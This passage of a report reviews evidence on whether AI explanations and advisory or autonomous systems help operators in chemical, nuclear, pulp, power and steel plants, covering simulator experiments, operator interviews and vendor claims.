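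*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit these explanations. The tests assume that models which give the same answers must have reasoned the same way, but a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make the answer worse. A plant could avoid that by getting the recommendation first and the explanation separately, but then nothing guarantees that the two are connected.

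A stated reason is therefore a useful suggestion of what to check, but it is not a record of the computation.

### Designs that limit the harm

The simplest protection is to take every number from the tool that computed it. In *TalkToAgent*, the calculations are the same every time, but the wording can vary even with identical settings. A screen could insert those figures into the text and show the chart beside it, so the operator can catch a sentence that doesn't match.

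Software should likewise copy the passage and page number from the retrieved document, so that the language model can't make up a reference. The operator still has to judge whether the passage applies to the current situation.

The system should also refuse to answer when it finds no support. The coordinator in *TalkToAgent* returns an error if none of its tools fits the question. Dutta's system had no similar safeguard for when the attribution was wrong, and he suggests adding a measure of uncertainty so that it can signal low confidence.

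A rule that blocks unsupported answers also blocks some good ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with equal fluency, but the manuals support only 80 of the answers. If the rule blocks 15 of the unsupported answers and 4 of the supported ones, 81 answers remain, 76 of them supported. The supported share rises from 80% to about 94%, but operators get no answer to 19 questions, some of them probably urgent.

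When a model proposes actions, software has to enforce the restrictions on them, because instructions alone did not restrain the models on the Tennessee Eastman plant. Alhazmi recommends blocking any intervention when the forecast shows that the plant will stay within its limits and targets without one. He also wants software to check each sequence of actions as a whole, and to stop a model from dropping a verified diagnosis unless new measurements contradict it. Vyas and colleagues recommend that plants log each proposal with its supporting documents, the result of the checks and what happened next. After an incident, this log would be better evidence than the model's own explanation.

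### Commercial troubleshooting agents

Companies already sell such systems to plants. The Texas company ControlRooms announced four agents in a September 2026 press release, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (Chemical Online). One agent detects anomalies, one uses engineering documents and operating procedures to suggest solutions, one records operators' observations, and one drafts the summary for the next shift.

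ControlRooms says that its technology is live at more than 30 plants and delivers tens of millions of dollars, and that one unnamed customer projects $25 million in extra earnings by 2030. The company gives no error rate, no comparison with plants that lack the system and no figures on how often operators follow the advice. It also does not say whether the suggestions quote the procedures they draw on.

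The company also promises that the agents improve with every alert, conversation and resolution. That could be useful, but the system an engineer reviews in January may then give different advice in June, which would be hard to fit into a plant's management of change process.

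## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

An explanation can raise an operator's stated trust in a system, make the operator more likely to accept its advice, or lead to more correct actions, and any of these can happen without the others. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) cite an earlier experiment in which people performed worse when they had any information about how a decision aid worked, although they said they understood it better. With only a questionnaire, the experimenters would have concluded that the information helped.

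When all the advice is right, accepting it is the same as acting correctly, so an experiment must include some wrong advice to tell the two apart. It must also include a group that gets the same advice without explanations. Most experiments in simulated plants have instead compared a complete support system with no system. If the supported group does better, the cause could be the explanations, the advice, an earlier warning or a clearer screen.

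### Faster reactions in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The European project CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems) tested the formaldehyde system, which is built on an influence diagram, with 48 volunteers, mostly students and many of them taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that everyone had an alarm list, production graphs and written procedures on screen. A group of 25 also had a box that showed the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take, sometimes with an exact value. The other 23 had to find and follow the right procedure themselves.

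Each participant handled three faults. Two were the nitrogen faults described earlier, a failed automatic control and a failed source, and the third was a failure of the cooling-water control. For the third, the obvious adjustment didn't help, so the participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

These are the average times, presumably in seconds, for 21 people in each group:

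| Fault | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | First action | 276 | 107 |
| | Correct setting | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen source | First action | 267 | 63 |
| | Correct setting | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling water | First action | 190 | 117 |
| | Correct setting | 788 | 680 |

The group with AI took its first action significantly sooner for both nitrogen faults. It reached the correct setting significantly sooner only when the nitrogen source failed. Neither difference was significant for the cooling-water fault, which was the hardest of the three and the only one that the first recommendation did not fix.

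These gains can't be credited to the explanations. The box could identify a fault before the alarm sounded, which gave that group a head start. They also had less to read than operators using the full written procedures. A box that showed only "switch the nitrogen valve to manual" might have saved just as much time.

Abbas and colleagues analysed the data further. They report 47 participants, although their two groups add up to 48. The group with AI had fewer alarms, opened fewer plant displays and chose settings closer to those an expert would use. But the two groups recovered the plant nearly equally often, and the consequences were nearly as serious in both. Acting sooner did not noticeably change how the scenarios ended.

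Abbas and colleagues report better overall performance without AI, which seems to contradict the other results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better performance with AI for the nitrogen faults. Both papers define performance by how quickly participants recovered, and recovery was faster with AI. The contradiction would disappear if a high score in Abbas and colleagues' later analysis meant a slow recovery.

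### Awareness and workload

Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing and what is likely to happen next. The CISC researchers asked participants to rate their own awareness after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also interrupted participants during the scenarios to ask about the state of the plant, what would happen next and how they saw the situation. The group with AI scored significantly lower on these questions.

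Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with AI relied too heavily on its advice, while those who worked through the written procedures learned more about the situation. That is plausible, since the group with AI opened fewer displays and looked mostly at the suggestion box. But someone who has the right answer early also has less reason to check other displays. The loss of awareness would matter most if the advice later proved wrong, a case the experiment was not designed to test. Abbas and colleagues treated the program's recommended values as ideal and measured how far participants departed from them.

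Abbas and colleagues write in their summary that the system increased awareness, but their results show a decrease. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the system noticeably reduced workload, but the overall workload index did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the index's six parts, only frustration was significantly lower with AI. Even with no real differences, at least one of six independent measures would look significant about 26% of the time. Heart rate was also slightly lower with AI, but this result was borderline, and Abbas and colleagues found higher skin conductance in that group, which usually indicates more arousal.

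The project asked participants to rate how explainable the advice was, which was the closest it came to testing explanations. Participants who gave higher ratings also tended to have better awareness. Perhaps understanding the advice helped them follow what the plant was doing, or people who already understood the plant found the advice easier to understand. The result may also be due to chance. Abbas and colleagues looked for correlations stronger than 0.4, and in a group of 25 people, about 5% of unrelated pairs of measures would exceed that. Thirty measures make 435 pairs, so about 20 such correlations would be expected even if none of the measures were related.

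Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the system when operators are short of time and encouraging them to work through the traditional procedures otherwise. This would limit the loss of awareness, though the experiment did not compare different ways of using the system.

### Finding the right nuclear procedure

A support system can also help by narrowing down which written procedure applies. 謝 (2010) built one for a nuclear plant in *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, a master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. The system matched unusual symptoms to the procedures for abnormal events and suggested the most likely ones. An experiment compared the system with the operators' usual way of diagnosing faults. According to Abbas and colleagues, the participants were 32 graduate students who had passed qualification tests and had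 backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators.

With the system, decisions took about 25% less time and were about 18% more accurate. Participants also made fewer errors and reported a lower mental workload. Accuracy meant solving the problem, so this is evidence that participants acted more correctly, not just that they trusted the system more. A related paper, *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, also reports easier diagnosis and fewer errors.

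This study also compared a whole system with no system, so the students may have benefited from seeing which symptoms pointed to a procedure, or just from having a shorter list of procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the study did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether these students also lost track of the plant.

### What five power-plant operators liked

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, reports a study that looked at explanations more directly and involved people who work at the Boxberg power station in Germany. It describes a dashboard that detects unusual behaviour in a 900-megawatt unit there. The dashboard uses a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings, so the network's output stops matching the real readings when something unusual happens. The dashboard then adds up the mismatch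 for each sensor and shows each sensor's share of the total in a ring chart. If three sensors had mismatches of 6, 3 and 1, for example, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

The dashboard also showed similar past events, related alarms, and a sensor's actual reading beside the reading the network predicted for normal operation. In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate every part of the dashboard from 0 to 4. The operators ranged from trainees to people with 40 years' experience and included field operators, who go out to inspect the equipment.

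All the operators gave the ring chart the highest rating. They said it would help them decide where to send a field operator. They also valued the comparison of actual and normal readings, because finding a sensor's normal limits in the existing control system takes many steps. They said the list of related alarms would save time by putting the relevant ones in one place. This surprised the researchers, who had doubted the list's value because operators can already see every alarm.

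These opinions are good reasons to build such a display, but the interviews did not measure how well operators could tell real anomalies from false ones, with or without the chart. An operator who finds a chart helpful might still send someone to the wrong place, as could have happened with the conflicting attributions for the Tennessee Eastman plant.

### Why visible automation helped nuclear crews only sometimes

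The most realistic experiments studied automation that acts by itself instead of giving advice. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them, all with licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The experiments tested transparency, the degree to which a display shows what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

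In two of the experiments, crews performed better when displays showed them the activity of controllers, interlocks, protective functions and other automation that handles individual components. In the third, the automation took over the plant and carried out the steps of procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Crews did not perform better with these displays.

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and colleagues summarise the findings more starkly. They write that as the automation became more capable, participants who received more information about it performed worst, although their trust was better calibrated. If so, the displays improved the crews' judgement of the automation but not how they ran the plant.

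One possible reason is distraction. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) warn that showing the inner workings of automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. As a demonstration, they cite a simulator experiment from 2009 that was reported in the 2019 paper. This is probably the experiment on automated procedures, although they don't identify it by number.

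The subject of the information may also have made a difference. When a valve won't open, an operator who sees that an interlock is blocking it learns about the state of the plant, which they need to know anyway. A display showing that a program has reached step 14 of a procedure mostly explains the program, so the operator still has to look elsewhere to find out whether step 14 was a good idea.

The operator's role also changes when software carries out the procedure. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) describes a simplified process simulation in which more automation led to better control in normal conditions but worse control and poorer awareness during faults. The experiment varied the amount of automation, not the explanations, but it suggests that people become worse at taking over when they do less of the work themselves,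 and a better display may not make up for the difference.

The three nuclear experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the automated procedures differed from the component automation both in what they did and in how the screens presented them. The same information might have helped if it had appeared on the ordinary plant displays.

Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should hide automation. They discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual and training. In two fatal crashes, the sensor gave a false reading and the pilots tried to counteract software whose actions they could not see. But electronic stability control in cars also acts silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and an explanation during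 a skid would help few drivers.

Skraaning and colleagues propose, as an idea for development, that operators of future nuclear plants get a simplified rationale without having to understand everything the software does. The best-known framework for transparency, which comes from military research, predicts that more information will improve performance, trust and awareness. In the studies they reviewed, however, improvements in performance and trust were inconsistent, and effects on awareness were weak or absent. They conclude that the evidence is not sufficient to inform design, and that the only known way to find out whether a display works is to test it in realistic conditions.

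An operator deciding whether to accept a proposed procedure has time to refuse each step, while a crew watching a program carry one out has to notice a problem and interrupt. The result therefore doesn't show that reasons for advice are useless, but it does show that a display can help experienced operators in one situation and fail to help them in another, even when the same researchers design the experiments.

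### When the advice is wrong

Many experiments outside process plants have tested people's decisions when AI advice comes with an explanation. Chen, Liao and colleagues report in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that these experiments have found no consistent benefit from explanations and suggest that explanations can make people rely more on the AI when it is wrong.

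Explanations can improve an operator's average accuracy even while leading the operator to accept more wrong advice. Suppose an operator receives 48 recommendations, of which 40 are right and 8 are wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 32 of the right ones and rejects 4 of the wrong ones, making 36 correct decisions, or 75%. If explanations make all advice more persuasive, the operator might accept 36 of the right recommendations but reject only 2.4 of the wrong ones on average. Correct decisions would rise to 38.4, or 80%, although the operator would now accept 5.6 wrong recommendations instead of 4.

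With the explanations, the operator takes four more good actions and 1.6 more bad ones. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would show an improvement, but the explanations make the plant worse off if following wrong advice costs more than 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 times as much as following right advice gains. In the earlier start-up example, a flooded column cost 100 times as much as a quicker start-up saved.

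Operators may also find the AI's errors hardest to catch when catching them matters most. In experiments on simple tasks with members of the public, Zhang found that people relied too much on AI recommendations, particularly when decisions were difficult and after repeated use of the system. Common explanations based on input features did not effectively reduce this overreliance. An operator facing an unfamiliar upset after months of good advice would be in both situations, though trained operators may behave differently from the public.

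### A maintenance experiment with deliberate errors

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that are close to process work, include wrong advice and separate the reasons from the advice. Their participants were 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in the process industry. A decision aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. The students saw 48 cases, and the aid was wrong in eight.

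Every student used four versions of the screen, for 12 cases each:

- The plain version gave the aid's estimate, the sensor readings and a table for converting readings into probabilities.
- One version added a chart of how much weight the aid had given to each reading.
- Another added if-then rules that led to the estimate.
- The last had both the chart and the rules.

The researchers designed the aid's errors so that an explanation could reveal them. In half of the wrong cases, the aid used a sensor that the imaginary company's rules did not allow. In the other half, it gave too much weight to a reading that the rules treated as doubtful. A student who saw the weights could, in principle, spot the mistake without redoing the whole calculation.

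The explanations still had no significant effect on how often students identified the right condition, followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. They also did not significantly change trust, confidence, workload or response time. The chart of weights came closest to helping. The odds of following correct advice were an estimated 61% higher with it, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance.

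The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the chart had no effect. For wrong advice, the chart raised the odds of a correct rejection by an estimated 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to more than a threefold increase. If students rejected half of the wrong advice on the plain screen, the rejection rate with the chart could be anywhere from about 37% to 77%.

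The interval is wide because each student saw only two wrong recommendations per version, or 48 in all. As a rough guide, an experiment would need about 90 wrong recommendations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct rejections from 50% to 70%. That would take 45 students, which is manageable, but 45 licensed operators would be much harder to recruit.

Including more errors would allow an experiment to use fewer people, but it would also change the task. The aid was right 83% of the time, far below what a plant would probably accept. At 97% accuracy, a participant would have to work through about 267 cases to see eight errors, and might well be less alert when the errors appeared. People who see frequent mistakes learn to look for them, so this kind of experiment may underestimate how much operators would rely on a more accurate aid.

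The students also had little need for an explanation. The researchers had taught them to read five sensors, look up the probabilities and calculate the answer, so they could check any estimate without knowing how the aid had reached it. Operators usually don't have a complete method for finding the right answer during a plant upset. An explanation might help them more, but they would also be less likely to notice if it was bad.

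### Reasons that can be checked

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. By this standard, showing how a program reached its recommendation is not enough if the person can't tell whether the recommendation is good.

Two explanations from the methanol column illustrate this argument. "The condenser is at its limit of 81" gives the operator something to check, so it should help the operator reject bad advice more often than good. "Temperature +12, pressure +8" may only make good and bad advice alike look more scientific.

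The maintenance experiment doesn't fit Fok and Weld's argument easily. Students could have caught some errors by comparing the displayed weights with the company's rules, yet the chart did not clearly help. A likely reason is that they had another way to check that was nearly as easy. To help, an explanation has to let operators check more quickly or accurately than they would without it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect, so it doesn't refute the argument.

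A newer experiment, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit from giving people something to compare. Online, 70 participants watched a video of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in a game-like world and saw four pictures from the video. Someone had moved, removed or blocked an object, and participants had to work out what had happened. For 37 of them, each picture came with an image of what the robot would have needed to see to take the right action.

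Participants had to pick the right object and the right change from lists, with a one in sixteen chance of guessing both correctly. Those who saw the extra images understood the cause significantly better. They were also more satisfied, trusted the robot more and found the task less demanding.

For a plant, the equivalent might be a display showing which readings would have led the program to recommend a smaller valve opening. The Boxberg dashboard already does something similar by comparing actual readings with normal ones. But recognising why a program failed is easier than deciding in advance whether to follow it. Participants in the coffee task already knew that something had gone wrong, which an operator has to find out.

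Participants' trust rose even though the robot had failed in all four tasks they watched. Their trust may have been reasonable, because the images made clear that someone had tampered with the robot's surroundings. But here too, a higher trust rating does not show that people would make better decisions about when to rely on the system.

### Remedies and their cost in time

If explanations make people accept too much of a system's advice, the system can prompt them for their own judgement before it shows the advice, as in the Mars-landing experiments described earlier. Participants in those experiments had no time limit, but operators often have one.

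The formaldehyde results give an idea of how much waiting for advice might slow operators. When the nitrogen source failed, the group with AI took its first action 204 seconds sooner on average. Withholding the advice for two minutes while the participant made a diagnosis would have removed about 60% of that advantage, unless the participant reached the right answer in that time. For the failure of the nitrogen control, the loss would have been about 70%.

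The operator would spend those two minutes looking at the plant instead of reading about the program, which might restore some of the awareness that the group with AI lacked. An extra two minutes would hardly matter in a planned start-up. In a fast upset, a plant could show the advice immediately and keep the exercise for training, but the operator would then lose the independent check when wrong advice does the most harm.

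Contrastive explanations, which give the reason for choosing one action over another, might take less time. *Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, 2023) reports an experiment on them in maintenance. These explanations are most useful when they compare the suggested action with the one the operator has in mind, which a system can try to predict without asking.

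*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people. The system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. These explanations improved people's skill at making decisions by themselves significantly more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did, and people's decisions with AI were no less accurate.

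Suppose the top of the methanol column is too hot and the AI suggests reducing the steam. An ordinary explanation might be that less steam will reduce the amount of hot vapour. A contrastive explanation could be that more reflux, which the operator probably has in mind, would also cool the top, but the condenser has no spare capacity. The operator learns when the usual remedy does not work, and can check the condenser.

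This could help with operators' loss of skill and their tendency to reject solutions that differ from their own. But operators who get better at working without the AI won't necessarily get better at detecting its errors. A persuasive argument against the operator's choice could do harm when the operator is right. The system would also have to predict what operators think during rare events, for which it would have few examples.

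Another remedy is to show reasons both for and against an answer. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* offers this in its design guidance as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire. In its example, the claim is true and the argument against it contains factual errors. An operator who saw a false objection to a good procedure would have to spend time disproving it, or might reject the procedure because of it.

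Microsoft advises designers to test these measures with the people who will use the system. For process plants, that would mean giving working operators both right and wrong recommendations, with and without reasons, and timing their responses. None of the plant experiments described here did all of this. They also did not use current language models, so they offer little evidence about how operators would respond to a fluent written explanation of a wrong procedure.

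## What do operators ask for, and what has won acceptance in working plants?

Operators at one pulp and paper mill made little use of a program that recommended how much of each chemical to use for bleaching pulp. According to Fikret, in *Explainable AI for the Process Industry*, most of them had many years of experience and found it hard to trust a program that did not always recommend what they would have done. The air traffic controllers described earlier also preferred solutions that matched their own. Fikret, who redesigned the program's screens in a project for ABB, does not report how often the recommendations were correct, so it is unclear whether the operators were right to disregard them.

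### What bleaching operators wanted to know

Fikret visited the mill with the project's partners, interviewed operators and talked to the engineers who worked on the program. The operators were interested in five kinds of question. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Why | Why does the program recommend less peroxide now? |
| How | How does the program work out its recommendations? |
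| Impact | What will less peroxide do to the other values I have to control? |
| Certainty | How sure is the program? |
| What if | What would happen if I used more instead? |

Fikret had not seen the impact question in earlier research. It makes sense in a plant, where one change usually affects several measurements. Only the "why" and "how" questions are about the program's reasoning. Impact and what-if questions are about the plant, and a forecast could be a better answer to them than an argument.

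The redesign had one version for normal running, when the program is reliable, and another for when something is going wrong in the mill. Fikret reports no test of whether operators used the redesigned program more.

For their master's thesis, *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) studied similar work at Swedish mills. They interviewed six operators, observed a seventh and had four operators try a prototype that forecasts pulp brightness. The mill's written bleaching recipe does not adapt to conditions, so experienced operators often depart from it, while newer ones tend to follow it or ask someone. One operator said it felt safe not to be formally responsible for the decision.

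The four people who tried the prototype particularly valued a screen that compared past forecasts with the brightness the mill achieved, and most saw it as the main reason to trust the program. One of the operators interviewed earlier had objected that conditions always change, so a good record could give a false sense of security. Both views are reasonable. The program's record on one kind of wood may be a poor guide to its performance on another, so it would be more useful to show how it did in similar conditions. Another operator asked for something similar, wanting to know whether the same combination of readings had occurred before and how often the crew had needed to make changes.

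The prototype also displayed a confidence of 42%. Most of the operators took this as the chance that the forecast would match the actual brightness, but one said the number meant little without context. He was right, because the chance depends on how close the forecast must be to count as a match. Suppose a match means within half a point of brightness, and the errors follow a bell curve. A 42% chance of a match then implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the forecast is two points above the lowest acceptable brightness, the pulp has almost a 99% chance of being bright enough. An operator who saw only "42%" might add chemicals the pulp did not need.

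The four operators gave the prototype average ratings of 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction on a scale from −2 to +2, although one rated it negatively throughout. One also doubted that he could trust any such system while the mill's sensors were so seldom calibrated, a problem that explaining the program would not solve.

### Trying out a change before making it

In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) let operators help design the screens, after an earlier AI system with explanations had failed with these operators. The operators run a digester, a vessel in which heat and chemicals remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together. They try to control the kappa number, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, but the effect of an adjustment usually takes several hours to appear.

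The researchers interviewed five operators and held three workshop sessions with six. They gave the operators printed sketches of possible screens to alter or throw away as they liked. In the first session, the operators came up with an interactive forecast. An operator would drag a planned adjustment, or a disturbance such as wetter wood chips, onto the graph and see the predicted kappa number change. All the groups liked it. Three operators new to the study then tried a mock-up and were also generally positive. One said that operators guess a lot today and could use the graph to test things.

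The mock-up could show that operators wanted this tool, but not that its answers would be right. The proposed design forecasts only 90 minutes ahead, so if a change takes several hours to affect the kappa number, the graph will end before the effect appears.

A forecasting program trained on plant records can also get the effect of an action backwards. Suppose operators cook the wood harder whenever they expect a high kappa number. The records will then contain many hours with both hard cooking and a high kappa number. A program that has learned only this pattern may predict that harder cooking raises the number, although it lowers it. The program could still forecast well as long as operators behaved as before, but it would mislead anyone who asked "what if I cook harder?" A dynamic simulator avoids this problem.

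### Displays that operators misread or ignored

Operators can misread an explanation in the same way. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a working dashboard with six pulp operators and eight copper plant operators. The dashboard forecast the kappa number or copper recovery and showed how much weight the program gave each sensor.

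Most participants did not understand the chart of weights at first. It helped them decide which sensors to look at, but those who knew less about AI thought a heavily weighted sensor was a cause of the predicted change. They were therefore puzzled that the kappa number was important for forecasting itself. It was important because its recent values are a good guide to its next ones. The copper operators also saw inputs such as the day of the month, which they never use to run the plant.

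Most participants also thought the program would adjust the important factors by itself, and a few thought it could change the plant directly, but it could do neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest the operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already had. An operator who believes a forecasting program will correct a problem may wait for it to do so.

The dashboard showed how precise past forecasts had been, but participants generally did not use this to judge the current one. Some mistook the ranges for limits within which the plant should stay, and even after the researchers corrected them, the display made little difference. This seems to conflict with how enthusiastic Ljungberg and Kjellberg's operators were about past accuracy. The form of the display may explain the difference, since a line of past forecasts beside the actual results is easier to read than a set of precision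 ranges. People may also value a feature when a researcher asks about it but ignore it when judging a forecast.

The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook based on three years of work by 15 partners, who studied eight uses of AI. Its findings on forecasting are mixed in a similar way:

- Operators found an overview of the sensors more useful than a list of available forecasting models, though they liked being able to choose a model.
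- They differed in how well they understood bands showing the forecast's uncertainty.
- They liked to see what had worked in similar situations, but old trends drawn over current ones confused them.

Operators at the Boxberg power station wanted their dashboard to alert them but leave the action to them. They also preferred to open it when needed rather than keep it always on screen.

The guidebook also warns designers that operators often do not separate a prediction from its explanation, although different programs may produce them. A clumsy explanation could therefore discredit a good prediction. The project advises getting the predictions working well before adding explanations.

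### Letting operators correct the system

Experienced operators often have information that the program lacks, such as that a load of wood is unusually wet. Hashmati and colleagues offered them several ways to pass this on. The operators were unenthusiastic about rating forecasts, because the work would improve the program without benefiting them. They preferred the interactive graph, where adding the missing information immediately gave them a better forecast. The final design also lets them mark a forecast as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and add a short comment.

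Operators can also choose among several forecasting models, and the researchers hope that operators will gradually stop using the inaccurate ones. That depends on operators choosing by accuracy. They might instead choose the model whose forecasts match their own expectations, and then they would miss the disagreements they could learn most from.

The researchers also suggested games. Workshop participants preferred a shared team score to a competition because, as one put it, they were all working towards the same goal. The operators who tried the later mock-up doubted that collecting points belonged in serious work at all, but they did want evidence that their comments improved the program. The operators in Zhang and colleagues' tests also wanted to know what effect their feedback had.

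Showing that effect quickly is difficult. According to the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, retraining a complex model can take hours or days, and operators may label similar situations differently. The guidebook's suggestions include expert review, giving more weight to input from experienced people, and sometimes accepting corrections only from qualified users.

Sharing knowledge also has social drawbacks. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) covers two years of trials of assistants that collect operators' solutions to production problems and pass them on to others. The assistants ranged from simulations run by the researchers to voice assistants on a live production line and chatbots built on language models. The study analysed the views of 40 factory operators and managers, who saw that problems could be solved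 faster but raised concerns about surveillance, the effort of contributing and tension between operators and managers. The study did not cover process plants, but the worry about surveillance would apply there too, because when operators explain in a comment why they rejected some advice, managers can also see who rejected it.

### How two valves at Yokkaichi came under automatic control

The reinforcement learning program at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi won acceptance in a different way. Yokogawa does not mention any explanation of individual valve movements in its account of the project.

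Conditions favoured the trial. Operators often had to step in when the process was disturbed, and the plant's staff said everyone wanted to automate the job. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the trial already knew the company's head of production engineering, because both had served on the committee that drew up Japan's guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety.

The program was trained on a simulator and then ran in advisory mode for six months. After a safety check, it ran in closed loop for the 35-day trial. Engineers revised it using data from the trial, and the new version took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown.

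Yokogawa does not describe the safety check or say who approved the change to closed loop. It also does not report how many recommendations the operators rejected during the six months in advisory mode, which would have been the most direct measure of their acceptance.

The staff could have gathered a lot of evidence in those six months. If the program made a recommendation every 15 minutes around the clock, they would have seen about 17,500 recommendations, though these would not have been independent tests. The column would also have run through different weather, which is one of the main things that disturb it.

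The change to closed loop shifted much of the job of judging the program from operators to engineers. During the six months, an operator had to be willing to enter each setting. Afterwards, the engineers and managers had to be satisfied with the program as a whole, including its limits and the arrangements for stopping it. They had weeks to look at its behaviour, while an operator had at most a few minutes for each move. Engineers do much the same when they commission an ordinary controller, testing and approving it before routine use, so that operators don't have to agree to every movement of a PID loop.

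The operators still had to decide whether to leave the program running, and an unfamiliar move could be a mistake or an improvement. Their phone calls during the trial show that the engineers' approval had not fully convinced them. According to the plant's staff, operators are now comfortable with the program and can learn new techniques by watching it. If so, experience with the program eventually reassured and taught them, as operators often expect explanations to do.

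A wrong move also does little harm here. The program holds the liquid level within 5% of its target, a separate safety system protects the plant, and operators can return to ordinary control. In the earlier start-up example, advice had to be right about 99% of the time to be worth following because mistakes were so harmful. If a mistake does only as much harm as a success does good, advice is worth following whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. One staff member put the program's reliability at 100%, which is better read as an expression of confidence than as a measurement.

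The same approach would be harder to use for a rare start-up, such as the one in the Osaka boiler trial.

### What Honeywell claims for Borouge

Honeywell is aiming at the harder work of handling abnormal situations. In the June 2026 announcement in Hydrocarbon Processing, it describes AI agents that detect these situations at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Abu Dhabi and deal with them on the operator's behalf. Honeywell's head of process automation says this "brings autonomous control rooms into production". However, the companies also call the work a proof of concept and say only that it could significantly improve efficiency. Borouge plans to demonstrate the technology further before deciding how widely to use it.

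Borouge's chief operating officer calls this the petrochemical industry's first autonomous operation by AI. Four years earlier, Yokogawa claimed a world first for the column at Yokkaichi, based on its own market survey and definition. The two companies may mean different things by "autonomous", as the program at Yokkaichi runs two valves continuously and the one at Borouge responds to abnormal events across a larger operation.

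This difference matters for acceptance because abnormal events are rarer and more varied than adjustments to a liquid level, so a live trial would take much longer to produce a convincing record. The most useful data would be how many events the agents handled, how often operators overruled them and what happened in each case. Until Honeywell or Borouge publishes such data, the announcement is evidence of what they hope to achieve, not of acceptance by operators.

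### How often operators follow advice in blast furnaces

Steelmakers have used advisory programs for a long time. *Application of AI techniques to blast furnace operations* describes an early expert system at Kawasaki Steel that recommended actions to operators and automatically set the temperature of the air blast.

*Risk- & Knowledge Management with Blast Furnace Process Optimization System* (Bettinger, Fritschek et al., 2018) describes a later system that the supplier Primetals Technologies developed with the steelmaker voestalpine. Before installing it, the supplier and the plant's staff spend a few weeks agreeing on its rules. This discussion reveals that experienced people at the same plant often disagree about the best way to run the furnace.

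When the system makes a suggestion, the operator has a set time to accept or reject it. An operator who rejects it must enter a reason, which engineers can use to find and improve bad rules. This also makes rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it, so a busy operator might accept a doubtful one to avoid typing. The system's records could show how often operators follow its advice and why they reject it, but Bettinger and colleagues publish no acceptance rate.

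The supplier reports that operators tend to keep the molten iron hotter than the target for safety, which wastes fuel. By its figures, the system runs closer to the target in closed loop and typically saves the equivalent of 5 to 15 kg of coke per tonne of iron, or 50 to 150 tonnes a day for a furnace that makes 10,000 tonnes of iron a day. The operators' caution is easy to understand, because the company pays for the extra fuel while the operators have to deal with a furnace that gets too cold.

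*An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) gives a figure that readers could easily mistake for an acceptance rate. The existing guidance system used model predictive control (MPC) and sometimes recommended the wrong action when the raw materials changed. Skilled operators could often cope with such changes, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate them. The network recommends raising, lowering or holding the amount of powdered coal blown into the furnace. To keep it from learning the operators' mistakes, the researchers relabelled coal adjustments that had turned out badly as "hold".

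They then compared the network's output with 15 days of furnace records. These are the shares of all the half-hourly comparisons:

| Operator's action | Network: raise | Network: hold | Network: lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 4.5% | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Hold | 7.9% | 63.0% | 6.5% |
| Lower | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

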